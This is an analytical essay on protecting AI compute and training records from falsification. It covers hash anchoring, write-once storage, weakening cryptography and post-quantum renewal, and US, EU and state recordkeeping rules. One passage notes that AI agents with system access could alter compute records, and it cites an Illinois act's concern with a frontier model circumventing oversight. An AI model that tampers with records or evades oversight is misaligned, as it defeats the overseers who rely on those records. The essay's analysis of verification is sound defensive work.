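
Anchoring still makes lying harder for anyone who does not yet know which records will matter. Haber and Stornetta imagine a company that time-stamps all its documents every day. By the time the company learns which ones are incriminating, it is too late to change them. In the Wells Fargo case, an anchored log from 2010 would have exposed Wolf's later addition without anyone having to spot a wrong date.

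An operator who plans a secret training run, by contrast, knows before the job starts that the record will be incriminating, so he can falsify it at once. Anchoring commits him to one account, which investigators can compare with electricity bills, chip purchases or a customer's invoice. They need such outside evidence to show that the account is false.

### Events that nobody logs

The operator could also leave job 3 out of the log and number job 4 as job 3, which would leave no gap in the numbers or the hashes. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly state that completeness is not a goal of their recorder. It protects the events that reach it but cannot guarantee that every event does.

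Certificate Transparency has a partial solution to the problem of omitted entries that computing lacks. Its designers intend browsers to eventually refuse any certificate that is not in a log, so a certificate that an authority left out would not work. A chip, however, will run a job whether or not anybody logs it. The operator could program the scheduling software to refuse unlogged jobs, but he controls that software and could remove the rule.

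Evidence of the missing event therefore has to come from outside the log. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes "compute accounting", in which a data center keeps a registry of what its chips did. A verifier checks the registry, partly by rerunning some of the declared jobs, and the data center then tries to show that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. Omitting job 3 would leave 8 million chip-hours unexplained. The operator could claim that the chips were idle, so the verifier also needs evidence about whether they were.

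Some researchers would collect that evidence from the network cables. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sketches tamper-evident devices that record random samples of the data entering and leaving AI chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes devices that hash all traffic between a data center and the outside world. The operator keeps the traffic, and a verifier can later demand the data behind any hash. Both sides can monitor the hashing equipment, so the operator cannot simply leave traffic out. These are designs for treaties between countries that distrust each other, and they need physical monitoring of the building to rule out hidden cables.

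A verifier need not check every record. If a fraction p of the records is false and she checks k of them at random, she finds at least one false record with this probability:

```
1 − (1 − p)^k
```

Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks would detect false records with 96% confidence if one in a thousand were false. But in a job log with 1,000,000 entries, a single false entry may be the only one that matters, and the same number of checks would have about a 0.3% chance of finding it. A verifier would do better to pick chips and hours at random and ask the operator what each chip was doing then. If a hidden job used 1% of all chip-hours, 300 such picks would have about a 95% chance of hitting it at least once. The verifier would still need an independent way to check the operator's answers.

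### Originals that are gone

A root can reveal that job 3 changed, but nobody can recover the figure of 8,000 from it, which is why the SEC rejected hashes as a substitute for WORM. Schneier and Kelsey likewise accept that cryptography can detect the deletion of log entries, but that preventing it takes write-once storage or a paper printout. Anchoring the root on a blockchain doesn't preserve the entries either, because the blockchain holds only the root. If the operator loses the entries, the regulator has a permanent copy of the root but nothing to check it against.

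An operator can combine the two approaches. In Crosby and Wallach's tree, the hash of a branch never changes once the branch is full, so the operator can write full branches straight to write-once storage. The write-once copy supplies the original, and the anchored root shows that nobody has swapped that copy for another. Their design also allows the operator to delete entries when the retention period ends. The operator keeps the hash of the deleted branch, so the rest of the tree can still be verified, and can prove that he deleted nothing he had to keep.

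### Three designs against five cases

The table below assumes that the locked copy, audit trail or log is in normal use and that somebody checks it. An "ordinary audit trail" is one that the firm's own administrators maintain, with no outside copy. An "anchored hash log" is a log whose roots go to an outside party every day, with no separate write-once storage.

Management can do more than a single administrator because it can order new equipment and direct several employees. It could replace a whole set of write-once disks, despite the serial numbers that the 1997 rule required. It could not replace an anchored log unless the outside party cooperated. It could refuse to produce the log, but the roots lodged with that party would prove that a log had existed.

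| Case | WORM | Ordinary audit trail | Anchored hash log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside intruder changes an old entry | Prevents changes to the locked copy | Detects the change if the intruder cannot edit the trail | Detects the change if the entry was already anchored |
| Dishonest administrator changes an old entry | Prevents the change unless he can bypass the lock | Can miss the change if he can edit the trail | Detects the change if the entry was already anchored |
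| Dishonest management rewrites old records | Prevents changes, but management may replace the whole storage | Unreliable, because management controls the trail | Detects the rewriting of anchored entries |
| Event never logged | Does not detect it | Does not detect it | Does not detect it |
| Original lost from the working system | Recovers it from the locked copy | Recovers it if the trail survives with the old values | Detects the loss but cannot restore the original |

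## What happens to a rule when the cryptography it relies on weakens?

An anchored log works only while nobody can break its hash function, and a signed root also depends on a signature algorithm. Cryptographers keep finding better attacks on both kinds of algorithm, sometimes while the law still requires a firm to keep its records. When an algorithm fails, old records still pass every check, but a forger can make false records that pass too, so passing no longer proves much about whether a record is genuine.

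### How SHA-1 declined

SHA-1 is a hash function that NIST standardized in 1995 and still hasn't fully retired. According to NIST, researchers announced a serious collision attack on it in 2005. A collision is a pair of different texts with the same hash. In 2006, NIST urged a rapid move to the newer SHA-2 family, which includes SHA-256.

A collision, meaning any two texts with the same hash, is easier to find than a replacement for an existing record. A hash of n bits has 2^n possible values, so finding a new text that matches a given record takes about 2^n attempts. Finding any matching pair takes only about 2^(n/2), because each new text can match any of the earlier ones. SHA-1 produces 160 bits, so a collision should take about 2^80 attempts. Vumetric's *Goodbye SHA-1* (2022) attributes the first practical technique to researchers from CWI Amsterdam and Google in February 2017. Their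 technique took about 2^63 attempts, roughly 130,000 times less work.

A compute operator could use a collision attack to prepare two versions of a file with the same hash, one reporting 8,000 chips and the other 800. It could anchor that hash and, years later, produce whichever version suited it. It could not use the attack to alter an honest record from last year, because it would need a different text that matches that record's hash. The attack is easiest in formats with room for hidden data, such as PDF, and much harder in a short log entry with fixed fields.

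NIST's policy makes the same distinction between new and old records. In August 2015 it told federal agencies to stop using SHA-1 for new signatures and time-stamps, but let them keep verifying old signatures with it (NIST, 2022). In December 2022 it said it would end the use of SHA-1 for all new protection by December 31, 2030. It will keep the specification available after that because it expects that people may still need SHA-1 to handle information protected earlier.

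The final date comes 25 years after the serious attack. Website security moved faster. Certification authorities stopped issuing SHA-1 certificates as of January 1, 2017, according to SecurityWeek. Browser makers were about to reject these certificates, so an authority that kept issuing them would have been selling a product that didn't work.

### Why quantum computers threaten signatures more than hashes

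Today's digital signatures rely on a mathematical link between a public key and a secret key. In RSA, a widely used signature method, the public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anybody who can find those primes can work out the secret key. Ordinary computers cannot do this for keys of the recommended size, but a large enough quantum computer could, using Shor's algorithm. It could use the same algorithm to work out the secret key from the public key alone in ECDSA, the other common method, which relies on a different mathematical problem.

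A hash function has no secret key to recover and no comparable structure to exploit. The best general quantum method for finding a text that matches a given hash is a faster search that cuts the number of steps to roughly its square root. For SHA-256, that means about 2^128 steps instead of 2^256, still far out of reach. In the NIST draft *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2024) therefore expected that quantum computers would not make it necessary to replace NIST's stronger hash functions.

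In August 2024 NIST published two signature standards designed to resist quantum attack. ML-DSA relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, while SLH-DSA relies only on hash functions. On October 27, 2026, NIST completed its schedule for withdrawing the older methods. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*, NIST will deprecate them after 2030, meaning users may keep using them but must accept some risk. After 2035 it will disallow them for new protection. Ivezic's *NIST IR 8547 Final* (2026) notes that the deprecation applies to RSA and elliptic-curve methods, including ECDSA, at every approved key size.

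The most sensitive federal systems must replace their current signature algorithms by the end of 2031. Private companies have no general duty to follow these dates, but Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026) notes that the dates matter to firms that supply the government. Nobody has yet built a quantum computer that can break the current algorithms. NIST set the dates early because past algorithm changes have taken 10 to 20 years to get from a new standard to full use.

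### A record signed in 2027 and checked in 2037

Suppose a compute operator logs a training job on March 1, 2027 and the law requires it to keep the record for ten years. The operator signs that day's root with ECDSA. It also sends the root to an outside time-stamping company, which adds the date and signs both with its own ECDSA key. An examiner asks for the record in February 2037.

By then NIST will have disallowed ECDSA for new signatures, but that alone doesn't make old signatures worthless. The 2024 draft by Moody and colleagues has a separate status, "legacy use", for algorithms that people may use only on already protected information, for example to verify an old signature. If nobody has built a quantum computer that can break ECDSA by 2037, the examiner can still check the time-stamp and rely on the result. Her main difficulty may be finding software that still supports the algorithm.

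Suppose somebody builds such a computer in 2034. Losing the operator's own signature matters little, because the operator could always re-sign an altered log. The outside company's signature did prevent the operator from backdating a new root, but anyone with access to the quantum computer can now derive the company's secret key and sign a false root dated March 1, 2027. The examiner can't distinguish that forgery from a genuine time-stamp. This also harms an honest operator, whose real time-stamp no longer proves that its record is old.

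Early quantum computers will be scarce, so most operators could not carry out this forgery in 2034. But several of the largest cloud companies, which are among the most likely compute operators, are developing quantum computers.

A record's signature may have to resist forgery for years, because an examiner may first check it ten years after the record was signed. Much advice on quantum computers nevertheless treats signatures as less urgent than secrets, because an attacker can copy encrypted data today and decrypt it in 2034, but forging a login in 2034 does nothing to a login that took place in 2027. Moody and colleagues make this argument about authentication, and it is correct for logins, where the system checks the signature immediately. According to ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems*, the US National Security Agency (NSA) also warns of attacks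 it calls "trust now, exploit later".

The NIST draft gives a simple inequality for secrets, which it calls Mosca's theorem. If X is the number of years for which data must stay secure, Y the number of years needed to change algorithms, and Z the number of years until a capable quantum computer exists, data are at risk when:

```
X + Y > Z
```

The inequality also applies to signatures that nobody renews. Suppose an operator at the start of 2027 needs five years to replace its signature system and keeps each record for ten years. It will make its last old-style signature at the end of 2031 and must be able to rely on it until the end of 2041, six years after NIST disallows the algorithm.

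Keeping a copy of the root in the regulator's files avoids much of this problem. If the operator sent the root to the regulator in 2027, then in 2037 an examiner can compare that copy with the operator's root without relying on any signature. She needs only a sound hash function and confidence that nobody has changed the regulator's copy. The same is true of a hash published in a newspaper.

### Renewing the evidence

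When the proof does depend on a signature, somebody can protect it again before the algorithm fails. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, published a format for this in 2007 as RFC 4998, *Evidence Record Syntax*. In its simpler form, a time-stamping service puts a new time-stamp on the old one:

```
2027:  t1 = time-stamp on the root, signed with ECDSA
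2030:  t2 = time-stamp on H(t1), signed with a newer algorithm
```

The examiner in 2037 works backwards from the newer time-stamp:

1. She checks t2 with the newer algorithm, which nobody has broken. This proves that t1 existed in 2030.
2. She checks t1 with ECDSA. Nobody could forge an ECDSA signature in 2030, so t1 must be genuine, and the root existed in 2027.
3. She uses the hashes in the tree to confirm that the record belongs to that root.

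This argument depends on ECDSA having been secure only until 2030, so a quantum computer built in 2034 doesn't affect it. The operator also has to keep whatever the examiner needs to check t1, including the time-stamping company's certificate and evidence that it was valid in 2027.

This method costs very little. A log with one root a day produces about 1,400 time-stamps between March 2027 and the end of 2030. The operator can put them all into one hash tree and buy a single new time-stamp for its root, without opening any job records.

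Replacing a weak hash function takes more work, because a new time-stamp on an old hash would preserve the weakness. RFC 4998 requires the operator to hash each record again with a new function, here called H2, and tie the result to all the earlier time-stamps:

```
new value = H2( H2(record) ‖ H2(earlier time-stamps) )
```

The operator then builds a new tree from these values and has its root time-stamped. This means reading every record in the archive, which could take a long time if the records are on tape. The operator must also have kept the original records, not only their hashes.

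Both methods work only if the operator renews the evidence before the old cryptography can be broken. If the operator waits until 2035, a year after somebody built the quantum computer, the new time-stamp proves only that t1 existed in 2035, when it could already have been a forgery. RFC 4998 describes how to renew evidence, but as a technical standard it cannot require a firm to do so or establish when a regulator should require it.

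The operator could instead use a newer signature algorithm from the beginning. The new signatures are larger. Regenscheid's (2026) slides for NIST list 2,420 bytes for the smallest ML-DSA version shown and 384 bytes for RSA with a 3,072-bit key. The difference hardly matters for a log that signs one root a day, since ten years of ML-DSA signatures would total less than 9 megabytes.

### The replacements may weaken too

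Using ML-DSA in 2027 would probably spare the operator a renewal in 2030, but nobody can guarantee that it will last until 2037. On November 30, 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack, found with its unreleased Claude models, on some of the lattice problems behind ML-DSA. According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, a panel of 21 independent cryptographers concluded that the attack falls far short of breaking the standard. At the key sizes people use, it needs far more computing than older attacks, which are already impractical.

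In the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), that panel recommended continuing to adopt the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the existing methods with far fewer resources. It also thought it reasonable to expect the attack to improve soon. Anthropic said the result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, the kind ML-DSA uses, according to ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026).

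The attack does not affect SLH-DSA, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic’s findings leave digital identity’s post-quantum transition on track*. An operator could therefore sign each root with both algorithms and tell examiners to accept a root only if both signatures pass. A forger would then have to break both the lattice-based and the hash-based signature. The review group encourages such combinations. NIST allows them but regards them as temporary because they add cost and complexity, and complicated software tends to have more faults. The extra complexity seems acceptable for an archive that is signed only once a day.

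Two days after Anthropic's publication, the NSA and two other US bodies disclosed that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The three bodies judged that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", but The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) reports that they did not name the affected systems. British officials said these discoveries were separate from Anthropic's lattice result, according to WSVN's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems*.

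There are good reasons to keep such details secret while people repair their systems. But a firm that waits for public news of a break may renew its evidence too late, because the first people to break an algorithm may not announce it. Renewal on a fixed schedule, with several years to spare, doesn't depend on disclosure.

### When the storage product ends

A storage product can be discontinued before a record's retention period ends, even if its cryptography remains sound. Amazon opened its Quantum Ledger Database, which did not involve quantum computing, to general use in September 2019. The database kept an append-only history of every change and used SHA-256 so that customers could verify it. Amazon ended support on July 31, 2025, less than six years later. A broker-dealer that had stored its daily record of trades there in the first week would have had to move the record before the SEC's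 six-year retention period ended.

Amazon suggested moving to Aurora PostgreSQL, a conventional database service without the same built-in verification. A customer that copied only its current figures would have lost their history. If it copied the history without the hashes, it would have had only an ordinary audit trail that an administrator might edit.

Physical media have the same problem. LTO tape, a common format for archives, comes in write-once cartridges that can last for decades. But the LTO-10 drives that went on sale in 2025 cannot read cartridges from earlier generations, so a firm must keep an old drive working or copy its tapes.

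Copying records to a new medium makes their integrity harder to prove, because the firm makes the copy itself, the new files carry new dates, and the firm will probably discard the old medium afterwards. A hash that an outsider already holds solves most of this problem, since the same data give the same hash on any medium. The firm should therefore export the complete history and compare it with the anchored root while the old system is still running, because nobody can use that system to investigate a mismatch once the vendor has switched it off.

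### Four rules that named their algorithms

Four rules from health care, drug control and road transport each name a specific cryptographic method or edition of a standard. They protect different things, and some concern data in transit more than stored records.

In July 2010, the US health department issued certification rules for health-record software that required a hash function with a security strength "equal to or greater than" that of SHA-1 to verify that health information had not changed. By then, a serious attack on SHA-1 had been known for five years, and NIST had urged people to move away from it four years earlier. The wording allowed vendors to adopt SHA-2 at any time, but software with only SHA-1 could still pass for five years. The department raised the minimum to SHA-2 in October 2015, over a year before the first practical SHA-1 collision.

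The Drug Enforcement Administration's 2005 rule for electronic drug orders has aged worse because it still cites FIPS 186-2 for signatures and FIPS 180-2 for hashes. NIST replaced the hash standard in 2008 and the signature standard in 2009, and has revised both again since. The old hash standard includes SHA-256 as well as SHA-1, so a supplier can still comply using a sound hash function. The signature clause is a bigger problem because FIPS 186-2, from 2000, does not include ML-DSA or SLH-DSA. If the agency leaves the text unchanged until 2036, the rule will require a signature method that NIST no longer allows for new signatures. A supplier could add a newer signature to each order but would still have to include the old one.

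When a US federal regulation incorporates an outside standard by reference, it covers only the approved edition, so the agency could not have avoided this by writing "FIPS 186 as amended". Each new edition needs a new rulemaking, which an agency can easily put off when nothing has visibly gone wrong.

US truck drivers record their working hours on electronic devices, and a 2015 rule prescribes how those devices compute a check value for each entry. The device adds up numbers that stand for the characters in the entry, keeps the last eight bits of the sum, rotates them three places and combines them with a fixed number. Eight bits allow only 256 values, so a random change has about a 1 in 256 chance of going unnoticed. Someone who deliberately changes the driving time can compute the correct new value by hand, because the formula is public and uses no secret key.

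This method never weakened, because it could never resist deliberate tampering by anyone who had read the rule. It is useful for catching transmission errors and careless edits. The regulation has other safeguards, including a requirement that devices keep the original entry when someone edits it. Still, an inspector who sees a valid check value might reasonably think it proves more than it does.

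The European Union was slow to replace the algorithms it prescribed for digital tachographs, which record the speed and driving time of trucks and buses. Its 2002 rules named SHA-1 and RSA with 1,024-bit keys. The attack on SHA-1 came in 2005, a year before the devices became mandatory in new vehicles. NIST stopped accepting 1,024-bit RSA for new signatures after 2013. The EU adopted rules with stronger algorithms in 2016, and these applied to new vehicles from June 2019.

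Older tachographs remained in the vehicles that already had them. The EU required vehicles in international transport to replace the first digital generation by the end of 2024, mainly because newer devices record border crossings. In the meantime, cards and devices of different generations had to work together, so the newer driver cards still carried the old algorithms. The new text came 11 years after the attack, and some vehicles on international routes used the old devices for another eight.

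| Rule | What it names | When that weakened | When the rule changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US health-record certification (2010) | SHA-1 as a minimum | Serious attack in 2005, practical collision in 2017 | 2015, to SHA-2 |
| US electronic drug orders (2005) | FIPS 186-2 and FIPS 180-2 | NIST replaced the editions in 2009 and 2008 | Not changed |
| US truck driving hours (2015) | An eight-bit check value without a key | Never resisted deliberate tampering | No known change to the formula |
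| EU digital tachographs (2002) | SHA-1 and 1,024-bit RSA | 2005 for SHA-1; after 2013 for RSA | 2016, for new vehicles from 2019 |

In the health and tachograph cases, the regulator chose SHA-1 or introduced it in devices after researchers had announced the attack, so slow amendment was only part of the problem. The drafters seem to have relied on what existing products used, as the SEC did with optical disks.

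### Germany's division of labor

Germany's cash-register law requires shops to protect their sales records but leaves the choice of algorithms to a federal agency. Parliament passed it in 2016 to stop shops from deleting sales to avoid tax. Electronic registers must have a certified security device, which signs each transaction and stores the result. The Federal Office for Information Security sets the technical requirements, and its guidelines name the permitted algorithms and key lengths. The office can revise those guidelines without an amendment to the tax code.

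This arrangement solves the problem of the frozen citation, but shops still have to replace hardware. In early 2023, one type of certified device lost its certification while businesses were still using it. The finance ministry tolerated its use for several months so that owners could replace it. This was sensible, since a restaurant owner can't judge a security module and had bought what the state approved, but it left the legal requirement for a certified device unenforced during those months.

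Losing certification does not by itself invalidate the signatures a device has already made. If the algorithm is still secure, the old receipts remain as trustworthy as before, unless the device lost its certificate because somebody could extract its key. In that case, the receipts would need renewal or some other support. A rule that only requires a certified device does not distinguish these two cases.

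The German model also gives a technical office considerable power over the costs of private businesses. The office could require many shops to buy new equipment by changing a guideline, without a vote in parliament. It has to publish its requirements and can allow transition periods, which partly addresses this concern.

### Does naming no algorithm work better?

Neither the CFTC's record rule nor the SEC's audit-trail option names a hash function, so neither prevents a firm from adopting a better one. But neither expressly requires a firm to replace a weakened one. A futures broker could still be protecting its logs with SHA-1 in 2032. A CFTC examiner could argue that this was not an "appropriate" control, but the agency has published no technical guidelines to support that argument, and the broker could reply that its system had never failed.

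Much of the economy will change algorithms without any such instruction, because large suppliers will do it for their customers. WSVN reports that, according to the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, about 70% of the country's internet traffic already has post-quantum protection. He expects small businesses with modern devices to receive the rest through automatic updates. In the same week, the internet company Cloudflare moved its own deadline from 2029 to 2027.

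These updates protect new traffic and new signatures, but not a time-stamp from 2027 in an archive. Somebody has to find the old evidence and renew it while the old algorithm is still secure. A supplier has little commercial reason to do this for a customer who hasn't asked, and the customer may not know that the evidence needs renewal. A technology-neutral rule is therefore most likely to fail with old records, which record-integrity rules exist to protect.

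A general duty like the CFTC's, read broadly, might require a firm to renew its time-stamps, because once anyone can forge them, the firm is arguably no longer ensuring that its records are authentic. But the firm would learn of this reading only when an examiner or a court applied it, and by then it would be too late to renew them.

Explicit instructions are not enough either. US agencies have had orders to prepare for post-quantum cryptography for several years. According to MeriTalk's report on the NIST schedule, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 24 of them and found that none had fully addressed three basic practices. The practices were listing their vulnerable cryptography, estimating the cost of replacing it, and testing the new algorithms. The auditors partly blamed a shortage of experts. A compute operator is likely to have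 better engineers than most agencies, but it may have less interest in maintaining ten-year-old records that could be used as evidence against it.

NIST (2025) uses the term "crypto agility" for the ability to replace algorithms while keeping systems secure and running. An archive also needs a list of which algorithm protects which records, so that the firm knows what evidence to renew. A rule could require the firm to keep this list without naming any algorithm. An examiner could then ask for the list in 2029 and see how many records still depend on ECDSA alone.

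The move away from SHA-1 certificates suggests another way to enforce a change. Browser makers could refuse a certification authority's certificates instead of inspecting the authority. A regulator that receives daily roots from compute operators could similarly announce that it will reject roots made with an outdated hash function from a certain date. Its software would show the next morning which operators had not switched. This would cover only new entries, so the regulator would still have to ask each operator for proof that it had renewed the old ones.

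## Which compute records would need protection, and what do current laws ask?

A regulator would have to use several records to work out whether somebody trained a large AI model. The records come from different systems, and different people have reasons to falsify them.

| Record | Where it originates | Who could falsify it | Who would gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identity | Sign-up forms, identity papers, payment details | The customer, a reseller, or the operator's account staff | A customer whom the law bars from the service, or a seller who wants the contract |
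| Job identity, including which model the job trained | The customer's own label, or the scheduling software | The customer or an administrator | A developer that wants a training run to look like other work |
| Start and stop times | The scheduling software | An administrator | A developer that wants a long run to look shorter, or an operator that overbills |
| Number and type of chips | The scheduling software and the equipment inventory | An administrator | A developer close to a legal threshold |
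| Total computation | A calculation from the chips' counters, or from chips, hours and speed | Whoever runs the metering software or chooses the formula | A developer close to a legal threshold |
| Hardware location | The equipment inventory and shipping papers | The operator's staff or a reseller | An owner that has moved chips to a country where export rules forbid them |

AI agents with access to these systems could now also alter the records. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded final passage, requires large developers to manage the risk of "a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms".

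### Total computation is a calculation

The Illinois act applies to models whose training took more than 10^26 operations. Nobody reads that total off a meter. An operator can estimate it like this:

```
operations = chips × seconds × peak speed of a chip × share of peak speed achieved
```

Suppose a developer uses 80,000 chips for 1,000 hours, each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, and the job achieves 40% of that speed. The total is about 1.15 × 10^26 operations, so the act applies. If the operator reports 30% instead of 40%, the total falls to about 8.6 × 10^25 and the act doesn't apply. An outsider could compare the chips and hours with purchase records and electricity bills, but the percentage comes from the operator's own measurements.

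Job identity matters for the same threshold because the act adds the computation used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further training of an existing model) to that of the original run. A run of 9 × 10^25 operations followed by further training of 2 × 10^25 crosses the threshold, but an examiner can see this only if both job records name the same model. An operator could record every chip count and hour correctly and still hide the total by giving the second job an unrelated label.

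### When the operator is also the customer

A cloud company that rents chips to a developer has some reason to record the work in full, since it wants to be paid for it. If its log under-reported the job, the invoice would contradict the log. The company may still want to protect its largest customer, but it would need that customer's help to keep the log and the invoice consistent.

This check is weaker when the two companies share an interest. The US Commerce Department's proposed rule for cloud providers (Federal Register, 2024) gives the example of an American company that invests in a foreign one partly by giving it credits for computing time. The investor then profits if the foreign company does well, and no bank has a record of a payment for the credits.

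The check disappears when a developer trains a model on its own chips. The company that would be subject to the threshold then runs the job, measures it and keeps the log. Its accountants may charge the computing to an internal budget, but the same management controls that record too. A broker-dealer trading for its own account would at least have a buyer or seller on the other side of the trade.

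The electric utility has some independent evidence from its own meter. If a chip and its share of the cooling draw one kilowatt, a job that runs on 8,000 chips for 1,000 hours uses 8 million kilowatt-hours. But the meter records only the site's total use. At a site running 100,000 chips, that job is 8% of the load, and the operator can attribute its power to other work.

### How compute logs differ from brokerage records

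Machines write most compute records, so a changed entry is more suspicious than it would be at a brokerage. Brokerage staff correct entries all the time, so an examiner who sees a changed trade has to ask whether the change was honest. Nobody has an ordinary reason to edit an old chip reading, because an operator who finds a faulty meter can add a correction and leave the original reading in place. But a fault or a deliberate change in the metering software affects every entry it writes, so no single entry will look odd next to the others.

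Compute logs are also continuous. A blotter becomes final at the end of the day, but a training job may run for six weeks. An operator that logs such a job only at the end has six weeks to decide what to record. Regular readings during the job would shorten that period but make the log much larger.

The table below estimates the difference in size for a cluster of 100,000 chips. It assumes 10,000 jobs a day, 500 bytes per job entry, and 200 bytes per chip reading (the chip's number, the time, the job, and figures for activity, memory and power). These are round numbers chosen for illustration, not measurements from a real cluster.

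| What the operator logs | Entries per day | Data per day | Data over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One entry per job | 10,000 | 5 megabytes | 9 gigabytes |
| One reading per chip per minute | 144 million | 29 gigabytes | 53 terabytes |
| One reading per chip every ten seconds | 864 million | 173 gigabytes | 315 terabytes |
| One reading per chip every second | 8.6 billion | 1.7 terabytes | 3.2 petabytes |

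The job log would fit on a memory stick. With a reading every ten seconds, the cluster would produce more entries in a day than the "hundreds of millions" of records that some brokerages failed to protect over years, according to FINRA in 2016. Even so, at an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing 315 terabytes would cost about $6,300 a month, which is very little for a company with 100,000 AI chips. Volume is therefore a poor reason to keep no readings, though it is a reason to consider which ones are worth keeping.

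Raw network traffic, by contrast, is too large to store in full. If each chip has a link that carries 400 gigabits a second, 100,000 chips can exchange up to 5 petabytes every second. The research proposals that use network traffic therefore rely on samples or hashes.

### European logging duties

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)". According to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the logs must help people identify when a system may present a risk or has changed substantially, monitor it after sale, and monitor its operation.

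An examiner can test whether a system records events by using it and looking for the entries. But Article 12 doesn't require anyone to protect those entries. A system still "allows for" automatic recording even if an administrator can edit the log without leaving a trace. Another duty in the Act might cover this gap.

The EU AI Act's *Article 19* also requires providers to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's unfinished compliance notes, gives the same minimum under Article 26 for organizations that use the systems. Logs kept for only six months could be gone before an examiner asks for them. In the Wells Fargo case, the SEC staff asked for the review more than two years after Wolf had written it.

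These duties start to apply on December 2, 2027 for some high-risk systems and on August 2, 2028 for others. They concern how an AI system behaves in use, not how much computing went into training it. A data center's job log for a training run isn't a log of a high-risk system's operation, so even a stronger Article 12 wouldn't cover most compute records.

Two draft standards may add what the articles leave out. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft from the European standards bodies, has a clause titled "Log protection, life cycle coverage and privacy" and another on storage and retention. Both clauses and the start of the next topic fit on one page, which leaves little room for detail, but a short clause can still set a test, as the SEC's audit-trail clause does. The draft builds on an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, which StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence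 — AI system logging* describes as covering common capabilities and requirements for logging events in AI systems.

*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one was out for comment. It also explains that a company following the European standard will be presumed to comply with the Act once the EU has adopted the standard for this purpose. The Act would then leave the technical detail to a standards body, much as Germany's cash-register law leaves it to a federal office. Comments can still change the wording of the clause on log protection, so it is too early to say whether the clause will be prescriptive or technology-neutral.

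### The US proposal for cloud providers

The Commerce Department's proposal of January 29, 2024 comes closest to a rule on compute records, and it mentions integrity. It would require American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and keep the evidence for at least two years after the account closes or the customer last uses it. It would also require them to report when a foreign customer trains a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

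The proposal defines integrity as "guarding against improper information modification or destruction", including authenticity and "non-repudiation", which means someone who made a record cannot later plausibly deny having made it. Taken alone, this definition would cover improper changes by anyone, including the provider.

The definition has less effect in the clause that uses it. Providers would need methods to stop outsiders, and employees "without a need-to-know", from gaining access to the records. The clause's examples are encryption "and/or other methods to protect the availability, integrity, and confidentiality of such records". The clause does not clearly cover an administrator who maintains the records, because he needs access to them and holds the keys, and it covers management even less clearly. The rule states a general principle, and the department said it was leaving providers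 free to design their own recordkeeping procedures.

The clause also protects only the identity records. For the training run itself, the provider would report the estimated number of operations, the expected start and completion dates, and the model of the main AI chips. It wouldn't have to report the number or location of the chips, and the proposal doesn't expressly require it to keep the logs behind the estimate.

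The report would be due within 15 days of the transaction or of the provider learning about it, so it may be a forecast. A provider would have to correct a report that was "inaccurate when filed". If a customer honestly expected to use 10^26 operations but used three times as many, this duty would probably not apply, because the original report was accurate as an estimate. The department could ask for more information, but only if it had a reason to.

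The proposal is stricter about lying. The person filing a report must certify that it is "true, correct, and complete", and the rule would forbid "falsifying or concealing any material fact". A willful violation could lead to a fine of $1 million or, for a person, up to 20 years in prison. These penalties would deter some false reports but wouldn't help an examiner discover one. The department asked for comments on whether to require internal or third-party audits of providers' customer checks, which could have helped a little with finding false reports.

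The rule would have been narrow in any case. It exempts accounts whose owners are all American, so it would have produced no record of an American developer training a model on rented chips. It also would not have covered a developer using its own cluster for its own work.

The proposal appears never to have become law. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists it as proposed and not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), based on a copy from March 2025. A tracking site's entry for it, Federal Register's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), also lists no final rule. The proposal's legal basis has shrunk too, because President Trump revoked the 2023 order behind the training reports on his first day in office in January 2025. The national emergency behind the older order on customer identity continues, according to a presidential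 notice on govinfo, so a later administration could revive the customer identity rules more easily than the training reports.

### California, New York and Illinois

Three states have passed laws regulating the developers of the most powerful models. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. New York's governor signed the final amendments to the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, and the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect on January 1, 2027, and was signed on July 6, 2026, according to the technology vendor Carahsoft.

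All three laws mainly require developers to publish safety plans and report accidents. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with* California's law, says New York and California require identical plans and transparency reports. A New York developer may redact trade secrets from what it publishes but must "retain the unredacted information for five years". California and Illinois have the same rule.

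The clause requires developers to retain records but not to protect their integrity. A developer that rewrote its unredacted safety assessment in the fourth year would break the duty to retain the original, but nothing in the clause would help anyone detect the change. None of the three laws appears to require an audit trail, locked storage or any other protection against alteration. They also don't seem to require a protected log of training computation, although Illinois uses training computation to decide which models its act covers.

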